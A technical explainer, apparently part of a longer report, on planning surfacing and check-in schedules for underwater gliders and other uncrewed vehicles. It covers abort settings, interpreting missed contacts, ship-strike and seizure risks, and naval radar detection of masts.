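The answers differ widely when the penalty for surfacing, c, is very large. With c = 100 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives 100 hours, but the exact answers are 86 hours for the first aim and 168 for the second. Trouble arises in 63 percent of 100-hour gaps, and the formula keeps adding penalties for new trouble when a vehicle is already in trouble. Anyone planning gaps of several days should decide which aim applies and solve the exact condition for it.

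Missed windows have a larger effect at ordinary gap lengths. Kaio and Osaki extended the model to checks that overlook a failure with probability b. With instant checks and a constant rate of trouble, their result multiplies the best gap by √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). If half of all windows pass with no pilot watching, the best gap in the example drops from 10 hours to 5.8. This assumes that misses are independent, but they usually aren't, because a pilot who is asleep or away for the weekend misses several windows in a row.

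Seaglider's delayed response has the same effect. If a pilot needs to see the data before writing an order, trouble lasts one and a half gaps on average instead of half a gap. This triples the trouble term, so the best gap is again 5.8 hours, close to the length of a single dive. Calling after every dive now gives an hourly loss of 0.347, against 0.421 for every second dive, so the delay reverses the earlier advice.

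The rate of trouble can also change during a mission. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, treated checks as a continuous flow and found the best number per hour at each moment. In practice, the planner puts the current λ into the square-root formula. A vehicle entering an area where trouble is four times as likely should halve the time between check-ins. Kaio and Osaki tested a refined version of this method on equipment that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Its cost was less than half a percent above the optimum, so there is little reason to use a more elaborate method.

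A more serious problem is that the formula treats every hour of trouble as equally harmful. A glider drifting toward a reef or a maritime border may be safe for ten hours, then hit the reef or cross the border in the eleventh. Minimizing the average delay isn't enough in that situation. The planner needs check-ins close enough together that an order arrives in time even after the longest possible wait.

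### Surfacing on an event

A vehicle that surfaces at fixed intervals makes unnecessary trips when nothing is happening and may report late when something does. It can instead surface when a measurement crosses a limit. *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2023), a review of how groups of vehicles keep track of their positions, describes a scheme in which vehicles surface for a satellite fix when a measure of how well they know their position falls below a limit. According to the review, resurfacing takes time and energy, and it reduces position errors less than a dedicated surface vehicle would.

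Seaglider also has event triggers, mostly for faults. With the manual's example settings, it abandons a dive if it reaches 1,090 meters, which is 100 meters below the target depth, or if the dive has lasted 24 hours. If the valve that controls its buoyancy lets oil through without a command, the software stops and disables whichever motor is running, in case electrical noise from the motor opened the valve. It then closes the valve and sends the glider up to call home.

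Event triggers make a long interval safer because the vehicle will report some kinds of trouble early, which removes those kinds from λ in the formula. But a trigger works only for problems that the vehicle can measure and that somebody anticipated before launch. A wrong waypoint, for instance, produces no unusual reading.

### Schedules the vehicle computes

In a self-triggered schedule, the vehicle computes the time of its next surfacing before it dives, using its current position, its speed and the data it has just downloaded. It can then surface at that time without having to keep comparing measurements with a limit, as an event-triggered vehicle does.

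Control theorists have developed this idea for groups of vehicles that share information through a cloud store, an online file that each vehicle can read and update only when it surfaces. Vehicle A surfaces, reads what B and C left there, adds its own plans, and dives. The vehicles never need to surface at the same time. But B may surface and change course while A is still underwater, which makes coordination difficult.

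Bowman, Nowzari and Pappas (2017), in *Coordination of multi-agent systems via asynchronous cloud communication*, solve this with what they call promises. Each vehicle stores its position, its velocity, the time of its next surfacing and the maximum speed it promises to keep to after that. Vehicle A can then calculate B's exact position until B next surfaces. After that, A can calculate only a region that contains B, which grows at the promised speed.

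The vehicles must gather at one point, and the algorithm measures progress by the squared distances between vehicles that share data. At each surfacing, a vehicle computes how long its planned movement is certain to help the group. It also computes a later time, up to which the dive as a whole is certain to do no net harm, even if its last part is counterproductive. A setting between 0 and 1 places the next surfacing between these two times. Near 0, the vehicles gather sooner but surface more often.

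The method also needs a minimum and a maximum time underwater. Without the minimum, the computed gaps between surfacings could become so short that a vehicle would have to surface infinitely often in a finite time. With it, a vehicle that can no longer be certain that moving is useful stays still until the minimum time is up. The maximum is needed because a vehicle computes that it never needs to surface again if it and all those it shares data with have stopped at the same point, even if the rest of the group is still scattered.

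With both limits in place, Bowman and colleagues prove that the group converges on one point if data links connect all the vehicles, directly or through others. They simulated five vehicles for 10 seconds of model time. A fixed schedule was guaranteed to work only if the gaps between surfacings were no longer than 0.433 seconds. Even with gaps of 0.43 seconds, it needed far more surfacings than the self-triggered schedule and brought the vehicles together more slowly. The simulated vehicles moved along a line, with no currents.

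Adaldo, Liuzza and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Agent Trajectory Tracking with Self-Triggered Cloud Access*, allow for disturbances such as currents, as long as their maximum strength is known. Their vehicles follow a moving reference point in formation, but only some of them, the leaders, can measure its position. Before diving, each vehicle calculates how wrong its planned velocity could become in the worst case, given the disturbances and possible course changes by other vehicles. It schedules its next surfacing for when this error could reach a set threshold. The method guarantees that every vehicle eventually stays within a fixed distance of its place in the formation, and that the time between surfacings never shrinks toward zero. If the disturbances die away and the reference point settles quickly enough, the remaining position error also disappears.

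In the first simulation, four vehicles surfaced 305 times in 2.5 units of time, with an average gap of 0.033 units. In the second, with fading disturbances, they surfaced 1,418 times in 10 units. The units have no stated physical length. If the average gap in the first run stood for a 330-minute Seaglider dive, a unit would be about a week and the run would last 17 days. Neither run includes a fixed schedule for comparison, so the counts show that the method avoids endless surfacing, but not that it needs fewer surfacings than a fixed schedule would.

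The same group's *Cloud-Supported Formation Control of Second-Order Multi-Agent Systems* extends the method to vehicles that control their acceleration, which is more realistic for anything with mass. The guaranteed error is proportional to the sum of the final threshold and the strength of the lasting disturbances. A stricter threshold keeps the formation tighter but can make the vehicles surface more often. In simulations, four vehicles seemed to surface less often as the formation settled.

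These results are good, but they come from mathematics and simulation, and all three papers assume that a vehicle at the surface exchanges its data instantly and without fail. The Slocum glider ru39 failed to connect on about one in seven call attempts. If a vehicle misses its call, the others keep calculating from an old entry, and the proofs do not cover that case. An operator could use a self-triggered schedule today to choose among safe intervals, but should not rely on its guarantee at sea.

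### The vehicle can call early, the human cannot

Event triggers and computed schedules speed up communication only from the vehicle to its pilot. A vehicle that detects a fault can start for the surface at once. The climb from 990 meters takes 165 minutes at the usual 10 centimeters per second, though a glider can rise faster by pumping more oil into its bladder. A pilot who learns that a fishing fleet has moved into the area has to wait until the next check-in window to contact the glider, unless a ship or gateway is close enough to reach it by sound.

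Even an order given in advance can take effect late. Seaglider's `$STOP_T` setting holds a date and hour after which the glider should stop diving, but the software checks it only at the surface. If the pilot sets it for 13:00 and the glider begins a 330-minute dive at 12:55, it stops at about 18:25.

Adaptive schedules can make it harder for people on shore to redirect a vehicle. They lengthen the gap between surfacings when the vehicle's own data suggest that all is well, but those data include nothing that people on shore have learned since the last call. In the simulations, the average wait for a new order would have grown as surfacings became rarer. Bowman and colleagues added a maximum time underwater so that the group would converge, and nothing else in their method limits how long a recall can wait. The promises in their method also restrict retasking, because a vehicle that has promised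 to move slowly must keep to that limit until the vehicles relying on it have surfaced and read a new one.

Whoever sets the schedule should therefore start with the longest acceptable wait for a recall, and let a formula or algorithm choose only among shorter gaps between calls. If that wait is 12 hours, a Seaglider making 330-minute dives has to call after every dive. Two such dives take 11 hours, but each may run to its limit of 375 minutes, and two of that length take 12.5 hours, not counting the time to raise the antenna.

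## What to do when a check-in is missed

Scheduled check-ins limit the delay in recalling a vehicle only if the vehicle makes them. When a vehicle misses a check-in window, people on shore cannot tell at first whether it has sunk, broken its antenna or failed to connect in high waves. The vehicle's software can detect that a call failed, but usually not why. Both the people on shore and the software therefore need rules written before launch.

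### Limits on the vehicle

Seaglider pilots can limit the length, depth and number of dives, and how many dives the glider may make without contact. The table compares the example settings in the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's manual, for a 990-meter dive that takes 330 minutes, with those of a December 2015 dive in Puget Sound, which had a target of 150 meters and 50 minutes. The log of the Puget Sound dive appears in a later revision of the university's *Seaglider File Formats Manual* (2012).

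| Setting | Manual's example | Puget Sound | What the glider does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$T_MISSION` | 375 minutes | 65 minutes | starts its surface routine, whatever its depth |
| `$T_ABORT` | 1,440 minutes | 120 minutes | enters recovery |
| `$D_ABORT` | 1,090 m | 210 m | aborts the dive and enters recovery |
| `$N_DIVES` | 0 (no limit) | 30 dives | enters recovery |
| `$N_NOCOMM` | 1 dive without contact | 5 dives without contact | follows `$NOCOMM_ACTION` |

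The last setting in the table, `$NOCOMM_ACTION`, is a sum of codes, each of which switches on one response:

| Code | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pump the bladder to its maximum after a single dive without contact, to lift the antenna higher |
| 2 | Enter recovery at the limit (overrides 4, 8 and 16) |
| 4 | Float for a set time before each dive, so that searchers can find the glider |
| 8 | Head for an escape point |
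| 16 | Keep returning to the current position |
| 64 | After twice the limit, wait 30 times as long between calls in recovery |
| 128 | Text the glider's position to shore |
| 256 | Accept signed orders by text message |

The manual's example value is 131, or 1 + 2 + 128, so the glider pumps to its maximum, stays at the surface and texts its position. A value of 21 with a limit of 10 dives is much more permissive, letting a glider that makes 330-minute dives continue its mission for 55 hours without contact before holding its position. Code 64 saves battery in a long silence by lengthening the sleep between calls from eight minutes to four hours, but a recall may then take four hours to reach the glider.

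Slocum software has 40 numbered reasons for an abort, according to SWFSC's *Abort codes found in Masterdata*. They include going too deep (7), running too long (8), staying at one depth (10), leaking (24), running low on charge (32) and going too long without communications (37).

How the glider then gets to the surface depends on how much of its control system still works. According to Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum manual*, the software usually aborts the mission, makes the glider buoyant and turns on its communication and location devices. If the main software has become unreliable, the low-level device drivers do this instead, and only a keystroke can end the abort. If the computer stops working altogether, it no longer resets a separate timer circuit, which after either 2 or 16 hours burns through a wire and releases a weight. The manual's sample mission aborts after 7,000 seconds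 without a reset, which leaves 200 seconds before a two-hour timer would release the weight.

Dropping the weight is a last resort because the glider then can't fly until someone recovers it. A log from Rutgers (2024) shows the software checking whether glider sbu02, which had a working depth of 360 meters and a crush depth of 400, needed to do this. The glider was already shallower than 360 meters, so the software kept the weight.

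Depth limits have to be far enough apart for one response to take effect before the next begins. In a January 2017 log from MBARI, possibly of a test, one limit ended the mission and a deeper one activated the burn wire. The vehicle was sinking at 2.3 meters per second and passed both limits in less than four seconds. A Seaglider sinking at its usual 10 centimeters per second takes almost 17 minutes to cover the 100 meters between its target depth and its abort depth, but a flooded one could sink much faster.

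### A Slocum that exceeded its time limit

On 7 March 2026 the Slocum glider sbu01 was about 150 kilometers south of Long Island, New York, when its software detected a leak in the forward compartment and aborted the mission. Rutgers (2026) logged a call from it seven minutes later. The glider then floated for more than two days, and by 23:53 on 9 March it had drifted 17 kilometers and used about 1 percent of its battery (Rutgers, 2026). It accepted a command to call back in 45 minutes.

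The software seems to have restarted overnight, because the count of aborts since the last reset fell from three to one. The glider began a default mission called initial.mi, which aborted at 05:59 on 10 March because it exceeded its time limit. About three minutes later, the glider started another mission, lastgasp.mi. A log from Rutgers (2018) shows that lastgasp.mi can start without a command, because it begins after initial.mi aborts unless the pilot presses Control-C within 120 seconds.

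On sbu01, lastgasp.mi kept the glider near one point. At 06:38 the glider was floating 30 meters from its waypoint and would dive again once it had drifted 100 meters away (Rutgers, 2026). By a later call at 07:59, it had switched between diving and climbing ten more times (Rutgers, 2026). The glider was therefore diving again after reporting a leak, probably without anyone having decided that it should. The default sequence would have started whether or not the leak was real. The leak may have been a false alarm, since the sensor in the forward compartment read about 2.49 volts in all four logs, close to ru39's reading in ordinary operation.

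The restart also lowered the glider's count of amp-hours used from 51.5 to 44.1, so any abort based on that count would come more than 7 amp-hours late.

Anyone relying on a vehicle to wait at the surface needs to know what it does after a restart. Seaglider's `$RELAUNCH` setting determines whether the glider resumes diving or enters recovery. A glider that was already in recovery when its software restarted returns to recovery regardless of the setting.

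### Carry on or stop

Under most of these rules, a vehicle either carries on until somebody tells it to stop, or stops unless somebody renews its permission to continue.

The Slocum glider ru28 aborted its mission on 18 October 2019 because its battery was low. It had a working connection to shore 13 minutes later, and the software counted down toward an automatic restart. Nobody typed anything, and the mission restarted about 18 minutes after the abort on the same depleted battery. According to the Rutgers (2019) log, the software would try the mission up to three times and then run lastgasp.mi indefinitely.

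Seaglider, by contrast, stops when its dive count reaches `$N_DIVES`, unless a pilot has raised the limit. To restart a stopped glider, the *Mid-survey Piloting Guide* tells pilots to raise the limit, end the command file with `$RESUME` and change the ending back to `$GO` once the glider has dived. If a pilot raises the limit to 50 during dive 38 and then stops paying attention, the glider will stop after 12 more dives, or about 60 hours. Setting `$N_DIVES` to zero removes the limit, so the glider keeps diving.

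Ocean Scout, a glider that works down to about 200 meters, renews its mission whenever it communicates with shore. Its command list, kept by SWFSC, includes an abort after a set time without communications from shore. That time can be set from one to seven days, with no option for "never". After the abort, the glider surfaces, sends its position and halts until someone clears the condition. This protects against a broken link, but an unattended computer on shore can presumably keep renewing the mission for weeks. The Seaglider count is better evidence of supervision because a pilot has to change a number, unless the pilot writes a script to raise it automatically.

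Stopping is safer when the vehicle has a safe place to wait and continuing could do growing harm, for instance by taking it into a shipping lane or another country's waters. If the vehicle is working properly and the waiting place is dangerous, it is safer to continue. The *Piloting Rules-of-thumb* advise minimizing time at the surface because gliders are much safer underwater, but they also advise staying at the surface if a pitch or buoyancy motor has a problem. A vehicle under ice may have no surface to stop at, and a covert one may be unable to surface for help.

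A vehicle that enters recovery too readily will do so for harmless failures. If 5 percent of windows fail independently, a Seaglider that enters recovery after one miss will do so about every 20 dives, or every four to five days. If it waits for two misses in a row, it will do so about every 420 dives, or roughly once in three months. Waiting for two misses seems better for most research missions, provided the vehicle can safely stay out of contact until the next window.

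### Reading silence on shore

With the manual's example settings, a pilot should not count a Seaglider's check-in window as missed until about 6 hours and 40 minutes after the dive began. The glider may take 375 minutes to start its surface routine. It then allows up to 15 minutes for a satellite fix and makes up to five calls. After 24 hours, a working glider should be in recovery and calling about every 10 minutes.

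Suppose a vehicle has a 0.5 percent chance of having been lost before a window, and a working vehicle fails to make contact 5 percent of the time. Out of 200 such vehicles, one is lost and 199 are working. About 10 of the working vehicles miss the window as well, so the chance that a silent vehicle is lost is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. At the next window only half a working vehicle, on average, is still silent, and the chance of loss jumps to 67 percent. After a third miss it is 98 percent. In general, if p is the chance of loss before the first window and f is the rate of harmless failures, then after n misses:

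chance of loss = p / (p + (1 − p)fⁿ)

This leaves out vehicles lost after the first missed window. Including them would raise the second figure by only about 1 percentage point if each gap carried the same risk.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes independent failures. A storm can spoil one call after another, and a broken antenna can silence a healthy vehicle for the rest of its mission. If each harmless failure has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, further silence means much less:

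| Misses in a row | Chance of loss, independent failures | Chance of loss, 80 percent repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 98% | 14% |

With repeated failures, loss becomes more likely than not only after 12 misses in a row. Calls every 10 minutes from recovery have the same problem, since a dozen failed attempts in one storm are closer to one miss than to twelve as evidence of loss. In the more extreme case where ice blocks every call, f is 1 and silence gives no evidence about whether the vehicle has survived.

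Pilots can reduce this uncertainty by checking on other gliders. If others using the same shore computer have also gone quiet, the fault is probably on land. If another glider in the same storm is calling on time, the weather is a less likely cause. A separate beacon helps most. According to Teledyne Webb Research's manual, when a Slocum aborts its mission, its software turns on a transmitter for Argos, a satellite system that can locate the glider without an Iridium call. Seaglider carries an acoustic transponder that can answer a ship's signal from underwater.

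An abort message, by contrast, is usually a sign that the vehicle has survived, because it had to reach the surface to send one. Rutgers (2026) reports that the glider ru26d was still on its mission near the Antarctic Peninsula in March 2026 after 46 aborts since its last reset.

Sending a ship makes sense when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the trip. If the trip costs a fifth as much as the vehicle and has a 50 percent chance of recovering a vehicle in trouble, the break-even chance of trouble is 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent. By that threshold, pilots would wait after one miss and send the ship after two in the first column of the table, and wait out the storm in the second. A ship can't recover a vehicle that has sunk in deep water, so pilots should lower the 50 percent if that is the most likely explanation for the missed check-in.

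Waiting makes the search harder. A silent glider that keeps moving at half a knot could be anywhere within 22 kilometers after a day, an area of about 1,500 square kilometers. After two days the area is four times as large. This growth is a good reason to have a vehicle hold its position after a few missed windows. If the vehicle is still sending its position and the pilot knows that something is wrong, the rule of thumb is simply to pick it up if possible.

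### The alarm for a crewed submarine

Navies cannot wait as long when a submarine with people aboard misses a report. NATO countries raise the alarm in stages. SUBLOOK means a submarine's safety is in doubt, and staff try to reach it and check where it should be. SUBMISS means it is missing, which starts a wider search and puts rescue units on alert. SUBSUNK means it has sunk or probably has, and starts the full rescue effort. The early stages use few enough resources that staff can start them on weak evidence and cancel them if the submarine calls.

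The Argentine submarine San Juan, with 44 people aboard, made its last contact on the morning of 15 November 2017. Overnight its captain had reported that seawater had entered through the snorkel and caused a short circuit and the start of a fire in the batteries. At 10:51 local time, about three hours after the last contact, underwater microphones used to monitor compliance with the nuclear test ban picked up a sound consistent with an explosion or implosion, but nobody connected it with the submarine for days.

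The navy announced on 17 November that it was searching. The next day it reported seven attempted satellite calls, which raised hopes that the crew was alive, but the calls turned out not to be from the San Juan. On 23 November the navy made the sound public, and on 30 November it gave up hope of rescuing survivors. A private company, Ocean Infinity, used underwater vehicles to find the wreck a year later at a depth of about 900 meters.

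A faster alarm probably would not have saved the crew if the hull collapsed at 10:51. It could have mattered if the submarine had been lying intact on the seabed with about seven days of air, because more than a quarter of that time would have passed in the first two days of silence.

The captain's report also makes loss a more likely explanation for the silence that followed. If a reported fault raises the chance of loss before the next window from 0.5 to 10 percent, and harmless failures occur at the same 5 percent rate, a single miss raises the chance of loss to 69 percent. Operators of uncrewed vehicles can likewise start a search after fewer misses if the last message reported a serious fault.

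### Ran's missed return

Ran was a propeller-driven research vehicle that the University of Gothenburg in Sweden used to map the underside of Antarctic ice. In 2022 it traveled more than 1,000 kilometers beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. Its operators brought it back in January 2024 to repeat the survey. It completed one dive under the ice but did not appear at the planned rendezvous after a later dive.

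According to the university, the team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones and found nothing. Its researchers do not know what happened, but they suspect that Ran got into difficulty under the ice and that something then prevented it from getting out.

Ran could not send messages from under the ice, so its silence during the dive gave the team no warning. The team could first learn of a loss when Ran missed its planned return. By then the vehicle might have been anywhere along its route, and the usual emergency measures offered little help. Dropping ballast under an ice shelf only pushes a vehicle up against the ice, where its radio beacon cannot reach a satellite. An acoustic beacon can still work there, but searchers have to get within range before its battery runs out.

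## Ship strikes, fishing gear and seizures at the surface

A ship can run over a vehicle that has surfaced to call its pilot, a net can catch it, and anyone with a small boat can pick it up. All of this can happen without the radar or radio search that a navy would use to find a covert vehicle.

Darvariu and colleagues say a glider spends 5 to 10 minutes at the surface each time it comes up. With four surfacings a day, that is 20 to 40 minutes daily, or 1.4 to 2.8 percent of the mission. A glider that floats for two days awaiting recovery spends as long at the surface as it would in about three months of ordinary check-ins.

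### The chance of a ship strike

Merckelbach (2011), in *Glider – ship collision analysis*, estimated the danger in the German Bight, a shallow and busy corner of the North Sea. The data were ship positions for July 2010 from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signals that larger ships and passenger vessels must send. Merckelbach divided the sea into cells 1 kilometer wide and calculated the chance of a collision while a glider crosses one:

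chance of collision = ρT × B/L × ψ

Here ρ is the number of ships per hour in the cell, T is the glider's crossing time in hours, B is the width of a ship and L is the width of the cell. The last term, ψ, is the chance that the glider is too shallow to pass under the hull. In a shipping lane with one ship an hour, a glider that takes an hour to cross the cell has a 2 percent chance of being in the path of a ship 20 meters wide. If the glider is too shallow 55 percent of the time, the chance of a collision is 1.1 percent.

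The water flowing around a hull may push a light glider aside. Merckelbach modeled this flow and found that it could reduce the ship's effective width to about a tenth of its real width. In a simulation, a large fleet of gliders then traveled back and forth along a 40-kilometer line through the recorded traffic. The table gives the results, apparently for one crossing of the line. The last column extends them to 30 days at 1 kilometer per hour, or 18 crossings.

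| Effective ship width | Can the glider pass underneath? | Formula | Simulation | Loss over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | no | 7.3% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 20 m | yes, 45% of the time | 4.0% | 4.2% | 54% |
| 2.6 m | no | 0.96% | 0.85% | 14% |
| 2.6 m | yes, 45% of the time | 0.52% | 0.44% | 8% |

The simulation confirms that the formula is a good shortcut, but both use the same assumptions about width and depth, so the simulation can't show which row is right.

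The value of ψ affects how much a surfacing schedule can reduce collisions. In water 20 to 30 meters deep, a glider is within reach of a hull more than half the time, whether or not it surfaces, so calling less often does little to prevent collisions. On a 990-meter dive lasting 330 minutes, it spends only about five minutes in the top 15 meters, plus its time afloat, so most of the danger comes from surfacing.

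A collision can also hurt people. A glider of 50 or 60 kilograms does no damage to a large steel ship, but computer models of a fast fiberglass boat indicate that the glider could pierce the hull at speeds above about 15 knots.

### How often operators lose gliders

Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, collected records of 205 missions that 12 European laboratories ran with 56 gliders between 2008 and 2012. They estimated survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which divides missions into short intervals and multiplies the fractions that survive each one. If 100 gliders are at sea and one disappears, the running estimate falls by 1 percent. A glider recovered as planned leaves the count without lowering the estimate.

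The laboratories lost ten gliders. The chance of surviving a 30-day mission was 90 percent for a shallow-water glider and 97 percent for a deep-water glider. Both figures have wide margins of error, and the shallow-water figure is based on only two losses. Missions ended early far more often than gliders were lost. A deep-water glider had only about a 50 percent chance of completing 90 days without its mission ending early.

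Most of these failures did not involve other vessels. Of 63 glider missions that ended early, leaks ended 15, power or battery faults nine, and buoyancy pump faults six. These were the three most common causes, so ship strikes and nets can each account for six at most. The true numbers could be slightly higher because four failures have no known cause, and a ship may destroy a glider without leaving evidence.

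The survey also provides a rough test of Merckelbach's estimates. It includes 12 missions by the same German research center, all in shelf seas, with a median length of 23 days. If the first row of the table were right and these missions had crossed similar traffic, the center would have lost about seven gliders. It flew all 12 missions with only two gliders, so it cannot have lost that many. The last row's estimate of less than one loss fits much better. Either the water pushes gliders aside or the pilots kept them away from the busiest lanes.

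Rudnick and colleagues replied to the survey with a much better record for their own Spray gliders, nine losses in 297 missions, or one per 8.6 years of operation. The European laboratories had ten losses in nearly 16 years of combined time at sea, or one about every 1.6 years. The comparison is not quite fair to them, because five of their losses were in polar waters, where rescue is difficult, while the Spray team built its own gliders and usually works close to land.

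The Spray figures also give a rough estimate of the cost of surfacing. Nine losses in about 193,000 dives is one in 21,000. For a glider worth $150,000, the expected loss is about $7 per dive from all causes, and surfacing accounts for only part of that. This is too little to justify a long gap between check-ins for a research glider in ordinary waters, though the expected loss would be far higher in a shipping lane.

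One Spray glider lost its entire tail fin, and the marks on it suggested fishing gear. The glider could still dive and report but could no longer steer, so it drifted until a research ship happened to be close enough to recover it. Its mission lasted 375 days.

Check-ins can also miss damage, because a badly damaged vehicle may still report its position and a normal battery voltage. *Autonomous detection of the loss of a wing for underwater gliders* (2020) describes two British Slocum gliders that each lost a wing during a mission. Their pilots found out only when they recovered the gliders, although the data showed that each one had become more buoyant and rolled toward the missing wing.

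### Planning around ship traffic

Currents can make a glider surface inside a shipping lane even when its pilot chose a waypoint outside it. *Risk-aware Path Planning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles using Predictive Ocean Models* (Pereira, Binney and colleagues, 2013) describes two planners that allow for errors in the current forecast. One minimizes the expected risk of a route. The other uses a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each action, so it can plan a response to each place where the glider might surface. In simulations, both had a lower collision risk than existing methods. The team also used current forecasts to plan routes for two real Slocum gliders. This showed that the approach is practical, but collisions are too rare for such a small trial to show that it prevents them.

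In *Trajectory Learning for Human-robot Scientific Data Collection*, Hollinger and Sukhatme (2014) start with a route that a scientist has drawn. Their software looks for the route that minimizes D + αR, where D is the deviation from the scientist's route, R is the risk of hitting a ship or land, and α is the weight given to risk. It offers routes for several values of α, and the scientist chooses one. In one simulation off Southern California, the scientist wanted data from a risky harbor. The software's route still visited the harbor but avoided its riskiest parts and the shipping lanes. Across the simulations, the software cut the risk of collision with ships by up to 51 percent.

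Vehicles that surface mainly for a satellite fix usually do so after a fixed distance, wherever that happens to be. Jimenez, Bays and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Surfacing Using a Poisson Process*, instead choose the places from a map of past traffic. A US patent on what appears to be the same method, *Planning of unmanned underwater vehicle surfacing events* (2026), gives the details. If an average of N ships per minute come within a chosen distance of a point, the chance that none does so during T minutes at the surface is:

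chance of no ship = e^(−NT)

The patent's example requires at least a 70 percent chance that no ship comes within 500 meters in five minutes. This is a loose limit, because if a vehicle surfaces three times and only just meets it each time, the chance that no ship comes that close is 34 percent. Most such ships would miss the vehicle, but their crews might see it.

The planner also blurs the traffic map according to how far the vehicle may have strayed since its last fix. For a trip across a 150-kilometer square, the planned route had three surfacings when the position error was 5 percent of the distance traveled, and seven when it was 20 percent. Several of the extra surfacings were in water with little traffic just before a busy area, where a fresh fix made the next surfacing safer. Errors in real navigation systems are much smaller, typically near 0.1 percent but sometimes above 2 percent.

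AIS data can omit the vessels most likely to net or seize a vehicle, because small fishing boats often don't have to carry the system and warships are exempt. A planner that waits for light traffic before surfacing a vehicle also needs a limit on how long it can delay a recall.

### The seizure near Subic Bay

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was collecting two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Stewart reported for Reuters that one glider was already aboard and the ship was about 500 meters from the other. A Chinese navy ship then sent out a small boat and took the second glider.

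The glider had just completed a programmed survey route and was returning to the Bowditch, according to *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (Cook, 2016). *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) identifies the Chinese ship that seized the glider as a submarine rescue vessel. The Bowditch radioed to demand the glider back. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the demand, and as they sailed away they said only that they were returning to normal operations.

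The United States formally protested, saying that the glider was lawfully collecting unclassified data such as temperature and salinity, which can help the military interpret sonar. It also called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning that no other country has jurisdiction over it. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, explain that a glider can't legally be a warship because it has no crew, but argue that it still has immunity as a government craft in noncommercial service.

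China's defense ministry said instead that a navy lifeboat had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships, and that China would return it "in an appropriate manner". KBIA's *China Says It Will Return Seized U.S. Underwater Drone In 'Appropriate' Way* (2016) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of dramatizing the matter. US officials replied that the Chinese ship had been following the Bowditch, so its crew knew whose glider it was. A safety check might explain why the crew lifted an unknown object from the water, but not why they left with it while its owner was calling them by radio.

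China also objected in general to US military surveys near its coast. But *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017) notes that the seizure happened outside the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea, and that no Chinese statement about it suggested jurisdiction over those waters. On 19 December, four days after seizing the glider, the Chinese ship handed it to a US destroyer, the USS Mustin, near the site of the seizure.

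A boat crew lifted the glider out of the water even though its owner was within a few hundred meters. White and Roskar, of the Consortium for Ocean Leadership, write that a Navy office in Mississippi operates these gliders remotely, but a satellite link could not stop the seizure. At half a knot, the glider could not outrun the boat. It could have escaped only by diving, and someone would have had to get that order through before the boat arrived.

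### Later finds and captures

In January 2018 the Houthi movement in Yemen published video of a captured US Navy REMUS 600, a propeller-driven survey vehicle. In December 2020 an Indonesian fisherman found a glider near Selayar Island that resembled China's Sea Wing design. Filipino fishermen found a vehicle marked "HY-119" off Masbate in December 2024, and police linked the marking to a Chinese underwater navigation and communication system. The fishermen in both countries needed no special equipment and were probably not looking for a vehicle.

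China has also continued to collect foreign equipment from the sea. China Daily's *Suspected US submarine detection condemned* reports that the Chinese coast guard retrieved electronic devices, which were suspected submarine detectors and not vehicles, that a US warplane had dropped near a disputed reef.

### Who else can reach the vehicle

While a vehicle is at the surface for a check-in, the pilot can send it commands, but anyone close enough can also seize it. The person setting the schedule therefore has to consider who else could be at the surfacing point, especially at the end of a mission, when the vehicle may float for hours while repeatedly reporting its position. Keeping the vehicle diving until the recovery ship is close, then bringing it up beside the ship and sending a boat at once, is safer. If it would be serious for someone else to obtain the stored data, the operator should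 set up encryption before launch or have the vehicle delete each file once shore has received it.

A glider on the deck of a fishing boat may still get a satellite fix and connect to shore, so a successful call does not prove that the operator still has the vehicle. The glider's speed is a better clue. In ten minutes, a current of 1 meter per second carries a floating glider 600 meters, while a boat traveling at 8 knots covers about 2.5 kilometers. The shore computer can compare successive positions and alert the pilot when the glider is moving faster than the current could carry it.

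## How navies detect a vehicle that comes up to communicate

Operators of a research glider want ships to notice it at the surface, while operators of a covert vehicle want it to go unnoticed. A navy that suspects a covert vehicle is nearby can search for its mast with radar, listen for its transmission, or look for it from ships, aircraft and satellites. Most of the published work is about submarine periscopes, which are much thicker than a glider's antenna.

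### Why waves hide a mast

A radar sends out pulses of microwaves and times the echoes. It can detect only the part of a vehicle above the water, because seawater absorbs microwaves. The curve of the Earth limits its range. *A History of U.S. Navy Periscope Detection Radar* (Shannon and Moser, 2014) gives the distance to the radar horizon, in nautical miles, as 1.23 times the square root of the antenna's height in feet. That is 27.5 nautical miles (51 kilometers) for an aircraft at 500 feet, and about 10 nautical miles for a ship's antenna at 70 feet.

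A target's radar cross section measures how strongly it reflects radar. Engineers usually assume a value of 1 square meter for an exposed periscope, the same as for a metal ball 1.13 meters across.

An echo of that size would stand out on a flat sea, but waves also reflect a little energy, and the radar adds up everything that comes back from one patch of water. The beam of the AN/APS-137, a US Navy aircraft radar from the 1980s, is 2.4 degrees wide, so at 10 nautical miles it covers a strip about 2,500 feet (760 meters) across. A narrower beam would need a wider antenna than the aircraft can carry, so the designers shortened the patch along the beam instead. An ordinary pulse of the same length could only separate objects at least about 250 feet apart. The APS-137 sweeps its frequency during each pulse and compresses the echo afterward, which reduces that distance to about 1 foot. This removes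 more than 99 percent of the water from the patch that contains the mast.

Echoes from breaking waves are harder to remove. The waves produce clutter spikes, strong radar echoes that can last several seconds, about as long as a cautious crew exposes a submarine's periscope.

### The periscope-detection program of the 1990s

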